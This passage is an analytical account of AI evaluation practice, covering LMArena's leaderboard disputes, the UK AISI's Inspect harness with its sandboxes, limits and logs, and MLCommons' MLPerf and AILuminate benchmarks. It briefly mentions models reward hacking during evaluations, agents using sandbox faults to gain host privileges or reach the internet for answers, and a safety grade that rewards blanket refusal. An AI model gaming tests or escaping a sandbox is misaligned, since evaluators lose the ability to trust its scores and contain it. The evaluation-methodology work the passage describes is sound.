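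Singh and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind, but their May 2025 preprint gives two figures for the gain. Testing 10 variants adds about 100 points according to a summary box, but testing 20 adds about 50 according to the main text. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because the best of 20 variants should score higher than the best of 10. The abstract of the version accepted by the NeurIPS conference, also titled *The Leaderboard Illusion*, gives no figure. Neither of the preprint's figures measures what happened on Arena, because both depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

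### Arena's reply

The organizers answered in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They accepted some of the recommendations and disputed several claims.

They objected most strongly to the simulated gain of 100 points, which they said came from an arbitrary choice of spread. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. This is a good estimate of the gain from luck, but it doesn't account for real differences between variants. The formula above gives 14 points for 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, and between 11 and 12 if about a third of the votes are ties, as they were between unrelated models in the votes that Bakshi and colleagues studied. LMArena also argued that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true only if the model that voters prefer is also the better one.

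LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals for the two identical copies overlap, and complained that the original paper had left them out. (The May version includes them.) The statistics are right but don't rebut the paper's argument. Singh and colleagues were showing that a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one, and that when the intervals overlap, the choice is luck. They did not claim that the two identical models differed in quality.

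LMArena also denied that large companies got special treatment. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The count for Cohere is a fair point, though at least four of those submissions were part of the experiments for the critique. The claim of an open policy is less convincing, because in the same reply LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one did not. An unstated option favors companies in regular contact with the organizers, since they are more likely to know about it.

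LMArena's reply was strongest on ArenaHard. It noted that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts, with a language model judging the answers, so a 112% gain there is not a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues had relied on a reported correlation of 98.6% between the two rankings, but later research gives reason to doubt it. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared Arena's human ranking with rankings in which a language model judges each answer against one reference model's. Across 12 reference models, the Kendall correlation was between 0.43 and 0.54, meaning that each of these rankings ordered only about 71% to 77% of pairs the same way as Arena's. Singh and colleagues' experiment still shows that training on Arena data can teach a model to answer Arena's questions in a way an AI judge prefers, but how many Arena points that is worth remains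 unknown.

Finally, LMArena said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity, not the 8.8% the critique had implied. The 8.8% covered only fully open-source models and left out open-weight ones such as Llama. In the May version, the two groups together have 38.6% of the data, close to LMArena's figure. The correction does not affect the finding that four companies (OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic) received 62.8% of the data. LMArena did not dispute that it showed the best models more often, and said it did so to give visitors a better experience. That is a sensible goal for a popular website, but the practice gives the leading developers more data.

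### Llama 4 Maverick

After Meta's 27 private tests, a version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the public leaderboard in April 2025. Meta had tuned that version to do well in conversation, but released a different one for download. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on a podcast that the released version "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

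Any developer who chose Llama 4 because of its rank therefore got a different model from the one voters had liked. This was a worse failure than lucky scores from private testing. Voters preferred the tuned version, so more votes would have confirmed its high score. The error was in the name on the leaderboard, and only a check that the tested and released models were the same could have prevented it.

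Zuckerberg concluded that people should be careful with such benchmarks and that Meta would concentrate on its products. That is reasonable advice, but it leaves out that Meta contributed to the confusion by choosing which version to submit.

### What changed by April 2026

The next table compares Singh and colleagues' five demands with the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026.

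| Demand in 2025 | Arena's rule in April 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Developers see private results first and may withdraw unreleased models | Not met |
| Set a public cap on private variants, for example three at a time | Multiple variants, limited only by the system's capacity | Not met |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models that are unavailable, outdated or both worse and dearer than others | Not met |
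| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for all public models, but more battles for new and leading ones | Partly met |
| List all retired models | A public list | Met |

#### Private tests and preliminary scores

A developer can still test a group of anonymous variants, receive the scores privately and release the best one. For public models, nobody can stop a test once Arena starts it, and Arena publishes the result. This prevents a company from hiding a bad score for a model that is already public, but the critique was about tests run before release.

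Arena chose instead to label scores that may be inflated. Under the May 2025 version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a score was "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A company with exactly 10 variants could gain 10 points from luck, even with 3,000 votes on each, and get no label. In September 2025 the site closed this gap by adding a "preliminary" label to the score of any model it had tested anonymously before release. But the 2026 policy requires only "enough" new votes, without giving a number. It also doesn't specify whether Arena drops the earlier votes from the calculation, though dropping them would be the simplest way to remove the luck completely.

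The label is a good remedy for noise, but it doesn't stop a company from using 27 trials to learn what voters like, and readers still can't tell whether a model was the only candidate or the best of 27. They could if Arena published the number of private variants next to each score, which wouldn't force developers to reveal unfinished models. Arena could do this even if it never accepts the demand to publish every result.

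The minimum number of votes has also fallen. Under the 2025 policy, public models stayed in testing until they had 3,000 votes, or fewer if the interval was already narrow enough to separate a model from its neighbors. Under the 2026 policy, models need at least 1,000 votes and typically get more. The standard error is 11 points at 1,000 votes, compared with 6 at 3,000.

#### Which model gets the score

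To appear on the leaderboard, a model must have public weights, a public programming interface or a widely accessible service. An unreleased model can also appear up to two weeks before release if the developer announces the date and confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the release version. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version.

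This responds directly to the Maverick episode. But the written promise applies only to models that enter the leaderboard before their release, and Arena does not explain how it would detect a difference between the tested and public versions of a closed model, whose weights it can't inspect. New votes after a release help detect such a difference if they come from the public version.

The April policy also allows the developer of a public model to choose its *system prompt*, a hidden instruction the model receives before each conversation. A developer could use it to ask for the style voters reward, so the score reflects both the model and the prompt. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version of the policy, does not mention this option. It also limits the leaderboard to models from their original makers and to services available worldwide.

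#### Sampling and access to data

In 2025 the policy gave exact sampling weights. A new model had a weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes and 1 after that, while models in the top ten had a weight of 3. The 2026 policy replaces these weights with a statement that the chances are "typically uniform", with adjustments for new and leading models, but it doesn't specify which models qualify. Because the new policy gives no numbers, outsiders can no longer check it against the battle records.

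Arena says that showing some models more often doesn't bias its scores, because it gives less weight to votes on those models. It improved this reweighting in July 2025. Reweighting makes the scores fairer, but companies keep the prompts they have already received, so it doesn't resolve the complaint about unequal access to data.

The policy also guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Much of the public's unpaid effort can therefore go into testing products for their developers. Arena shares conversations from those tests with the developers to help them improve their models.

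In May 2025 LMArena said that from July it would share all the votes behind the leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce the scores. In its 2026 policy, Arena offers only "a fraction of the data", but still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with what it releases. With the open code and a fraction of the votes, outsiders can check the method and get approximate scores, but they can't confirm a two-point lead at the top. According to research that Chen and colleagues cite, removing a handful of votes can be enough to change the winner.

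## 2024: Inspect, the British government's open test software

On 10 May 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, released Inspect, a test harness it had written, free of charge. AISI studies whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological harm, and whether AI systems could escape human oversight. Public votes on which of two answers people prefer can't settle such questions, for example whether a model can break into a computer network.

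EleutherAI's harness already existed, but each of its three basic request types involves a single text. Breaking into a computer system takes many steps, and the model needs the result of each step before choosing the next.

The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) gives two motives for sharing the software. Michelle Donelan, the minister who approved the release, presented it as proof of British leadership. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said collaboration on safety testing required a shared approach, and hoped safety institutes, research organisations and academics would build on Inspect. Allaire (2024), Inspect's lead developer, argues in *Case Study* that open code also earns trust because outsiders can review the methods. Inspect's MIT licence, still in force in September 2026 (UK AI Security Institute, *inspect-ai 0.3.271*, 2026), lets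 anyone use, change or sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice.

### The parts of a test

A test in Inspect is a *task* with three parts. The *dataset* holds the items, each with an input for the model and a target, which is the correct answer or guidance for grading. The *solver* is the procedure that gets an answer from the model. The *scorer* compares that answer with the target.

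For a set of short factual questions, the solver can be a single call to the model. The scorer might look for an exact match or ask a language model to grade the response. The tutorial for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* warns that the grader is, by default, the model under test. Evaluators who plan to publish a comparison should name a different grader.

Splitting a test into parts lets an evaluator change one part and keep the others. For example, an evaluator can run the same programming problems with a simple solver and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because the problems and the marking are the same, any difference in the scores comes from the solver or from chance.

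A solver can also give the model *tools*, such as a command line, a text editor or web search. An *agent scaffold* is the program that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps. Inspect's built-in scaffold runs a loop in which the model reasons, requests an action and receives the result.

### One hacking task from prompt to score

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a common exercise in computer security, the player has to find a short piece of text (the flag) hidden on a computer. Inspect's tutorial includes one in which the model can run shell commands and Python code, with three attempts and a limit of 30 messages. The test runs like this:

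1. Inspect reads an item from the dataset, which contains the challenge, some files and the correct flag.
2. It starts a new *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment, and copies the files into it.
3. It sends the model the challenge, some instructions and a description of the tools.
4. The model requests a command, for example to list the files. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and sends back the output.
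5. The model keeps requesting commands until it submits an answer or reaches the limit.
6. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag. If it doesn't, the model can try again until it has used its three attempts.
7. Inspect records the item as correct or incorrect, saves the full record and deletes the sandbox. After the last item, it averages the scores.

These settings strongly affect the score. If the instructions and the challenge take up two messages, and each action adds a request and a result, the model gets 14 actions, including the one that submits its answer, so a model that needs 15 fails. Scores from three attempts are not comparable with scores from one, because a model with three attempts finds out if its first answer was wrong.

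Measuring the probability a model assigns to the correct answer can't replace letting it run commands in the sandbox. Given only the challenge prompt, any model that hasn't memorized the exact flag assigns it a probability close to zero, even if the model could find it in five minutes, because the flag is in the sandbox and not in the prompt. The model's later choices also depend on the output of commands it hasn't run yet. Because Inspect needs only the model's written output and tool requests, it can test closed models in the same way as open ones.

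### Sandboxes

The model writes the commands in a test, so nobody knows in advance what they will do. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the commands into it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute built its own sandboxes because existing ones were too limited. For example, some could run Python code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet.

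Evaluators can choose how strong the isolation is. Docker, the simplest option, uses *containers*, which separate programs from each other but share the core of the host computer's operating system. For riskier tests, AISI provides a connection to Proxmox, which runs complete virtual machines. AISI advises evaluators to consider separately which tools the model has, how well the sandbox protects the host computer, and what the model can reach over a network.

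The UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing* explains that Inspect cuts the Docker sandbox off from the network by default. But if evaluators supply their own configuration, even just to give the sandbox more memory, it completely replaces Inspect's, and Docker allows outgoing internet access by default. An evaluator who forgets the line that disables network access can let a model look up published solutions to the test or reach other people's computers.

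Inspect also gives every item its own sandbox, so that one attempt can't affect another. Since October 2026 it has blocked Docker sandboxes from writing to folders on the evaluator's computer unless the evaluator expressly allows it. Without this protection, an agent could rewrite a configuration file and give later sandboxes more privileges. Custom tools and the built-in web search run outside the sandbox, however, and can still use the internet when the sandbox can't.

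### Limits on time and tokens

An agent can get stuck and keep trying indefinitely, so evaluators set limits. Inspect can cap time, messages, model calls, tokens or cost in dollars. When an item reaches a limit, Inspect still scores it, "nearly always" as incorrect, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*.

A time limit can be unfair if one company's servers are busier than another's. Inspect offers a limit on working time, which leaves out time spent waiting for a connection or retrying a failed request. But for some services, Inspect can't separate retries from real work, so it counts both. A token limit avoids this problem, but it favors models that use fewer tokens for the same work.

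The limits also affect how capable a model appears. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each ran some of their hacking tests with different token budgets. With larger budgets, leading models succeeded more often and solved some tasks for the first time. AISI reports that since about November 2025, these models have been able to make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow, which would be 5 to 25 million tokens for a limit of 500,000. A score on an agent benchmark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget, and a low limit can hide the difference between a good model and a very good one.

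### The log and its viewer

Inspect writes a log for every run. The log contains the settings, the model, the token counts and any errors, along with each item's input, messages, target and score. A viewer displays the log in a web browser, and an evaluator can publish the viewer and logs together as a website.

The logs make scoring faults much easier to find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* gives the example of a scorer that treats "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. In the viewer, readers can filter for answers marked wrong and compare the answer the scorer extracted with the correct one to see whether the model or the scorer made the mistake. Faults of this kind remained in the Open LLM Leaderboard's mathematics scores for about eight months.

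Evaluators can also correct a score afterward. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, Inspect's editing function keeps the original value and stores the editor's name and reason. This is useful for honest corrections but doesn't prevent tampering, because editors type in their own names and the same software can change a log without using the editing function. The record can also have gaps. On 28 October 2026, the developers fixed a fault that had left some agent commands out of the transcript.

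### Inspect Evals and its volunteers

At first, Inspect had few ready-made tests. In November 2024 AISI, the London nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute launched Inspect Evals, a collection of existing benchmarks rewritten for Inspect. Allaire wrote in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had until then each written their own versions, so they duplicated work and nobody reviewed the code.

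Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe the collection's first eight months in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. All three worked at Arcadia Impact and helped run the project. In that time the collection grew to more than 70 evaluations, including GPQA, the hacking benchmark Cybench, and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful requests.

Volunteers did much of the work in groups of 5 to 10 engineers, each working for five weeks under one project manager. Before writing any code, a volunteer had to submit a plan that covered the scoring and how to check the result. The manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan and the code. Reviewers then read the logs to make sure that a leading model or a person could complete the items. Reading the logs can reveal a broken tool, which would make every model look worse than it is, or *reward hacking*,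 in which a model gets points without doing the intended task.

#### Matching the published score

Abbas and colleagues also required each new version to come within 5% of a published result. Mismatches were fairly common, often because the original authors hadn't reported details such as the sampling temperature.

The rule is weaker than it looks because many volunteers couldn't afford a full run and could instead test a random subset of the items, spending at most $100 or covering 10% to 20% of the data. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the published score is 80%, and a volunteer runs 100 items. The volunteer's score would have a standard error of nearly 4 points. If the rule means 5 percentage points, a correct version would fail the check about one time in five, and a version with a fault that lowered the score by 5 points would pass about half the time. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge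 that small subsets add noise and can miss rare but important cases.

#### How many runs are enough

Repeated runs cost money and reduce only the error from a model's inconsistency. To decide when to stop, Abbas and colleagues run 100 random items ten times each and estimate two quantities. One is how much the model's score on the same item varies between runs (the within-item variance). The other is how much the average score varies from item to item (the between-item variance). They then choose a number of runs K for which:

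within-item variance / K ≪ between-item variance

If a model scores 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with a within-item variance of 0.04 and a between-item variance of 0.12, the standard error of its score over K runs is √((0.12 + 0.04/K)/198). This is 2.8 points for one run, 2.6 for four and 2.5 for sixteen. Going from four runs to sixteen quadruples the cost but barely reduces the error, so the money would be better spent on more questions.

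Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing two models with the question-by-question method that Miller proposed. Like HELM's makers, they don't adapt the prompts to each model, and accept that this may favor some models.

#### Faults

Abbas and colleagues report that papers left out details and that the original benchmark code often had bugs, but they don't count the faults. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from September 2025, describes problems in the collection itself more specifically. It draws on feedback from six AISI staff and two at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's counterpart. Some evaluations crashed. Others ran with badly configured tools or undetected reward hacking, which is worse because they still produced a score. Some stopped working when a piece of Hugging Face software moved to version 4.0.0. Several users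 therefore ran their own checks before trusting a test, duplicating work in the way the collection was supposed to prevent.

### From one collection to a register

Inspect's collection of ready-made evaluations grew too large for one team to look after, so on 8 May 2026 the project stopped accepting code for new ones. As Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains, contributors now keep the code in their own repositories and submit a short file that points to it. The project then lists the evaluation in a public register. By late 2026 Inspect's website listed more than 200 evaluations.

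Claude Code checks whether each submitted evaluation runs, whether its description is accurate and whether its code is safe. Contributors can appeal to the maintainers, who can overrule Claude Code's decision. An Anthropic product therefore helps decide which tests enter a register that people use to evaluate Anthropic's models. The risk of bias is small as long as the checks stay this technical, but a person or another company's model should review rejections of tests that make Claude look bad.

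The register leaves maintenance to the contributors, some of whom will lose interest. The rules for the older collection have become stricter. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, accepts code changes only from approved contributors. Everyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it.

Several organisations now share responsibility for the software:

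| Part | Maintainer in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI and Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded |
| Connections to Kubernetes, EC2 and Proxmox sandboxes | AISI |
| Connection to Modal sandboxes, and the analysis tools Scout and Viz | Meridian Labs |
| Inspect Evals | Generality Labs, a London nonprofit |
| Evaluations in the register | Their contributors |

Arcadia Impact, which had managed Inspect Evals under contract to AISI since January 2025, no longer appears as its maintainer.

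Inspect changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists 11 releases between 6 and 31 October, four of which included changes that could break existing code. Anyone repeating an old test needs to know which version the evaluator used.

### Who uses Inspect

The most visible adopter is Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on AI progress. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) announced that the group had rebuilt its public results site around Inspect. For tests that Epoch AI runs itself, readers can usually click on a score to see every prompt, response and mark. To open the logs, they must solve a puzzle that is hard for bots, which is meant to keep the questions out of training data. Epoch AI withholds the logs for a set of competition mathematics problems because of copyright discussions, and for FrontierMath, a set of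 very hard mathematics problems, it shows only the logs for the ten public questions.

Epoch AI's results also show why logs are useful. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI's average over 16 runs was 55%. The choice of questions can't easily explain the gap, since both figures are for the same benchmark. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, though it can't identify them because developers often don't report their prompts. Readers can check Epoch AI's side of the comparison in its logs. They can also see that Yi-34B-Chat scored 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format.

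Apollo Research, which evaluates leading models, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. The group says in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that it expected Inspect to add features it would have needed months to build itself, such as secure sandboxes for agents, and that converting tests for partners who used other software had been painful. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Mischa Spiegelmock of METR, another independent evaluator, describes Inspect as "absolutely central" to METR's work. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect and contributes code to the project. Other software can also read Inspect's logs. Transluce's *Inspect*, for example, explains how to import them into Docent, a program for analyzing transcripts.

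CAISI based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, according to an AISI employee quoted by Arcadia Impact. AISI says other government institutions also use Inspect, but doesn't name them. There is less evidence that AI developers use it. Allaire wrote in 2024 that frontier labs were among Inspect's contributors, without saying which. A company can contribute code, perhaps to make its own models work with Inspect, and still use something else for its published scores.

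### One tool for everyone?

The strongest argument for a common tool is that some parts, most clearly a secure sandbox, are difficult to build and nobody gains from building them twice. In mid-October 2026, Inspect's developers fixed a fault in which reading a file from a Docker sandbox could unpack an archive prepared by the agent on the evaluator's own computer. Everyone who updated got the fix, whereas ten teams with separate harnesses would each have had to notice the danger themselves.

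A common tool can also make results comparable, but only if people use the same settings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evals* lists two versions of DS-1000, a set of 1,000 data-science problems. In one, the model writes the code directly, while in the other it uses an agent scaffold. Frontier-CS, a computer science benchmark, also appears twice, once with 238 problems and once with 172. Two evaluators could therefore both report an Inspect score for Frontier-CS after giving their models different tests.

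The main argument against a common tool is that its faults affect everyone who uses it. Abbas and colleagues themselves warn of single points of failure and of a "monoculture" that misses important abilities. Inspect's October 2026 changelog lists several faults of this kind. Two scorers had given perfect marks whenever their clean-up step reduced the correct answer to an empty string. A blank option in a multiple-choice question could shift the letters of the other options. When an evaluator ran several downloadable models at once through Hugging Face's software, Inspect could use the wrong model to answer a request. These faults may not have affected many published scores, but each could produce a wrong score that looked plausible.

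Independent software makes such errors easier to notice. Hugging Face understood its MMLU problem in 2023 because it could run the same models through three programs and compare the results. If everyone had used the same program, the scores would have agreed without being any more reliable.

Another risk is that one government will set the priorities. In 2025 Arcadia Impact asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time staff for Inspect Evals, up from 1.5. Budget pressure and a new tax requirement instead reduced the number to 1.2, and Arcadia Impact expected to have only about two thirds of the engineering time it considered the minimum. A British budget decision threatened to slow repairs for American government testers and researchers elsewhere.

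AISI's influence over Inspect has limits. The licence lets anyone copy the code and keep developing it without AISI, and Meridian Labs now shares the work. Apollo Research had worried about losing control, but found that the developers often added features the morning after Apollo requested them. It still disagreed with some design choices, including how strictly Inspect checks data types.

On balance, a common tool makes sense for sandboxes and logs, because shared fixes bring large benefits and a common format lets outsiders read each other's records. The case for a common scoring tool is weaker. When a score matters to a government or a buyer, someone should check it with separately written code, or at least grade a sample of the logs by hand.

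### What an open tool leaves closed

Anyone can download Inspect, but some of the tests that AISI runs with it are private, including the hacking tests that AISI and Irregular used for their study of token budgets. Keeping tests private is reasonable because published tasks could end up in training data, and some tests of chemical or biological knowledge would be dangerous to publish.

Secrecy weakens Allaire's argument about trust. He wrote that open code lets independent researchers check the platform's methods and results. They can rerun a public benchmark in full, but reading the harness code for a private one won't show them whether the tasks are too easy, the answer key contains errors or a sandbox lacked a tool the model needed.

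On 18 June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems around Inspect, such as those for isolating tests, controlling access to models and running very large ones. The guide helps other organisations build similar laboratories, but it doesn't open AISI's private tests to inspection. Publishing the number of items, the scaffold and the token limit for each private test would help outsiders interpret the scores without revealing any questions.

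## 2018 to 2026: MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes its own tests

AI companies also write tests together, through a consortium called MLCommons. Its oldest benchmark, MLPerf, has measured the speed of AI hardware since 2018. The consortium's safety benchmark, AILuminate, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. When MLCommons launched AILuminate in December 2024, it presented MLPerf's record as a reason to trust the new benchmark, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). But AILuminate works quite differently from MLPerf and lacks much of what makes MLPerf trustworthy.

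### MLPerf: competitors as inspectors

A company that sells AI chips would like to choose the test that best suits its chips. It can also gain speed unfairly by using shortcuts that make a model train faster but leave it less accurate. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes how companies and universities formed a group to agree on a fair comparison. MLPerf Training times how long a system takes to bring a model up to a fixed level of quality, and sample programs define the model and the training procedure exactly. A companion benchmark measures *inference*, which means running a finished model. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) credits it to more than 30 organizations and 200 engineers and practitioners. Its rules had to cover systems from small devices to data centers, which differ in performance by a factor of at least 100,000.

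A round of MLPerf has four steps:

1. A working group agrees on the models, datasets and rules.
2. Each company runs the tests on its own hardware and submits the results with its code.
3. The other submitters inspect the entries, file objections and discuss them with the company concerned.
4. MLCommons publishes the results of all the accepted entries together.

The companies test their own systems, so MLPerf isn't independent in the usual sense. The review makes up for much of this, because a rival chip maker has the skill to spot an illegitimate shortcut and a commercial reason to report it.

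Rivals could also abuse the review. Under MLPerf's rules, a two-thirds vote of the submitters, rounded up, can set the rules aside or exclude an entry as deceptive or "not of interest to the community". With 20 submitters, that takes 14 votes, so seven can block an exclusion, while with only three submitters, two can exclude the third's entry. Reviewers are not supposed to argue over details just to disqualify competitors. Committee decisions do not set precedents, so a lasting change has to be written into the rules.

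The MLPerf group set up MLCommons in 2020. Its members fund it, although academics, individuals and small startups can join for free (MLCommons, *Get Involved*). Members' voting representatives can chair working groups and stand for the board (MLCommons, *Join Our Community*).

MLPerf is still active after eight years, unlike HELM and the Open LLM Leaderboard. In September 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reported the first results from NVIDIA's Vera Rubin hardware and an AMD entry with 512 processors. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reported that the November training round included an NVIDIA system with up to 10,240 processors and that Google kept pace.

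### Twelve hazards and 24,000 prompts

MLCommons released its first safety benchmark, version 0.5, in 2024. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the benchmark's makers found faults that could give people a false sense of safety, and more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on the next version. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how that version, AILuminate 1.0, works.

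AILuminate gives a chatbot prompts that invite harmful answers in 12 categories:

| Group | Hazard categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy, intellectual property |
| Contextual (harmful only in some settings) | Sexual content, specialized advice |

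A written standard defines which answers are violations. For example, a chatbot may explain what nerve gas is but may not help anyone make it. A character in a story may urge an accomplice to rob a bank, but the chatbot may not urge the user to rob one.

For medical, legal, financial and election advice, the standard requires only that the answer contain a disclaimer or refuse to advise. A chatbot passes if it recommends the wrong dose of a drug but tells the user to consult a doctor, and fails if it gives the right dose without a disclaimer. The benchmark doesn't measure usefulness either, so a chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade if the judging were accurate. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* acknowledges this but calls such a system an outlier.

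MLCommons bought the prompts from three suppliers, which it chose from more than 25 candidates. Half the prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful. The other half imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitate an expert who keeps adapting an attack until it works.

MLCommons split the 24,000 English prompts randomly into two halves, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Developers can practice on one half, and MLCommons keeps the other secret for official tests. It calls the practice half "public", but only 1,200 of its 12,000 prompts are openly available, and the rest must be requested. MLCommons also holds prompts in reserve. If a chatbot does much worse on these than on the official set, its developer has probably fitted it to the official prompts.

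### A secret panel of judges

Each official test produces 12,000 responses, too many for people to read every time, so a group of language models judges them. Some are open safety models that MLCommons trained further, and others are general models with special instructions. Three people labeled each response in the training examples, and the majority decided the label.

The judges can be made stricter or more lenient according to how certain they are. Ghosh and colleagues measure this with *entropy*:

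H = −(p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p))

Here p is the probability a judge gives to "unsafe". If p is 0.99, the entropy is 0.06 and the verdict is probably right. If p is 0.5, the entropy is at its maximum of 0.69 and the judge gives both verdicts equal probability. The team can move the threshold to miss fewer violations, but this causes more false alarms.

MLCommons does not disclose the judge models, their training data or how it combines their verdicts. It has a sound reason, since a developer with a copy of the judges could block every answer they would reject and get a perfect score without having a perfectly safe chatbot. But this secrecy means outsiders need good figures on how often the judges are wrong, and Ghosh and colleagues give none. They say only that the judges rarely pass unsafe responses, that they wrongly flag safe ones at a "high" rate, and that the resulting uncertainty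 can span several grades.

They also argue that the errors matter less because the models used for comparison go through the same judges. This is only partly right. Suppose the judges miss 5% of unsafe responses and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones:

| System | True rate of unsafe responses | Measured rate | True ratio to reference | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 14.3% | 0.33 | 0.63 |
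| Reference | 15% | 22.8% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 45% | 48.3% | 3 | 2.12 |

False alarms move every system's grade toward the middle of AILuminate's scale. System A gets Good when it should get Very Good, and system B gets Fair when it should get Poor.

The judges' errors also make the top grade, Excellent, nearly impossible to earn. It allows violations in at most 0.1% of responses, or 12 out of 12,000. If the judges wrongly flagged 1% of a perfectly safe chatbot's responses, it would have about 120 recorded violations.

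### What a relative grade means

Except for Excellent, every grade depends on a ratio:

ratio = system's rate of violations ÷ reference system's rate of violations

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violations |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the higher of their two violation rates. This guarantees that at least two small open models get Good or better.

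As the reference improves, an unchanged chatbot gets lower grades. This is what would happen to one with violations in 9% of its responses:

| Reference rate | Ratio | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | Very Good |
| 12% | 0.75 | Good |
| 5% | 1.8 | Fair |
| 3% | 3 | Poor |

MLCommons intends this because it wants expectations to rise with the technology. Grading this way is reasonable for comparing products on sale at the same time. But a buyer can't tell from a grade how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, and a developer whose grade rises from Fair to Good may simply have improved faster than the reference.

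The reference rates were surprisingly high. MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, a report on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, gives the cut-offs for each hazard, from which the reference rates can be calculated. For indiscriminate weapons, the Good grade extends to a violation rate of 36.6%, or 1.5 times the reference rate, so the reference rate was 24.4%. The lowest of the 12 reference rates was 11.1%, for hate. A chatbot could therefore break the rules in more than a third of its responses about indiscriminate weapons and still get a Good grade for that hazard. Some of those violations were certainly false alarms, but outsiders can't tell how many without the judges' error rates.

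### The first grades

Ghosh and colleagues left the grades out of their paper because MLCommons might correct them later. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the 15 systems:

| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with a moderation filter |
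| Fair | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without the filter |
| Poor | OLMo 7B |

The filter raised both Mistral models by one grade, which is a good argument for testing whole products instead of bare models. MLCommons included OLMo, from the nonprofit Ai2, as a control and expected it to do badly because it was older and its makers had put less work into safety.

Gemma 2 9B shows how much the grades depend on the choice of reference. It is small enough to be a reference candidate, and its Very Good grade means it had at most half as many violations as the reference. If MLCommons had used the best small model as its reference instead of the second best, the model that defined Good would have been graded Fair at best.

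### Other languages and missing names

Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, with more than 24,000 prompts, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). The official French results list only three systems: Mistral Large with its filter, rated Very Good, and Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini, both rated Good.

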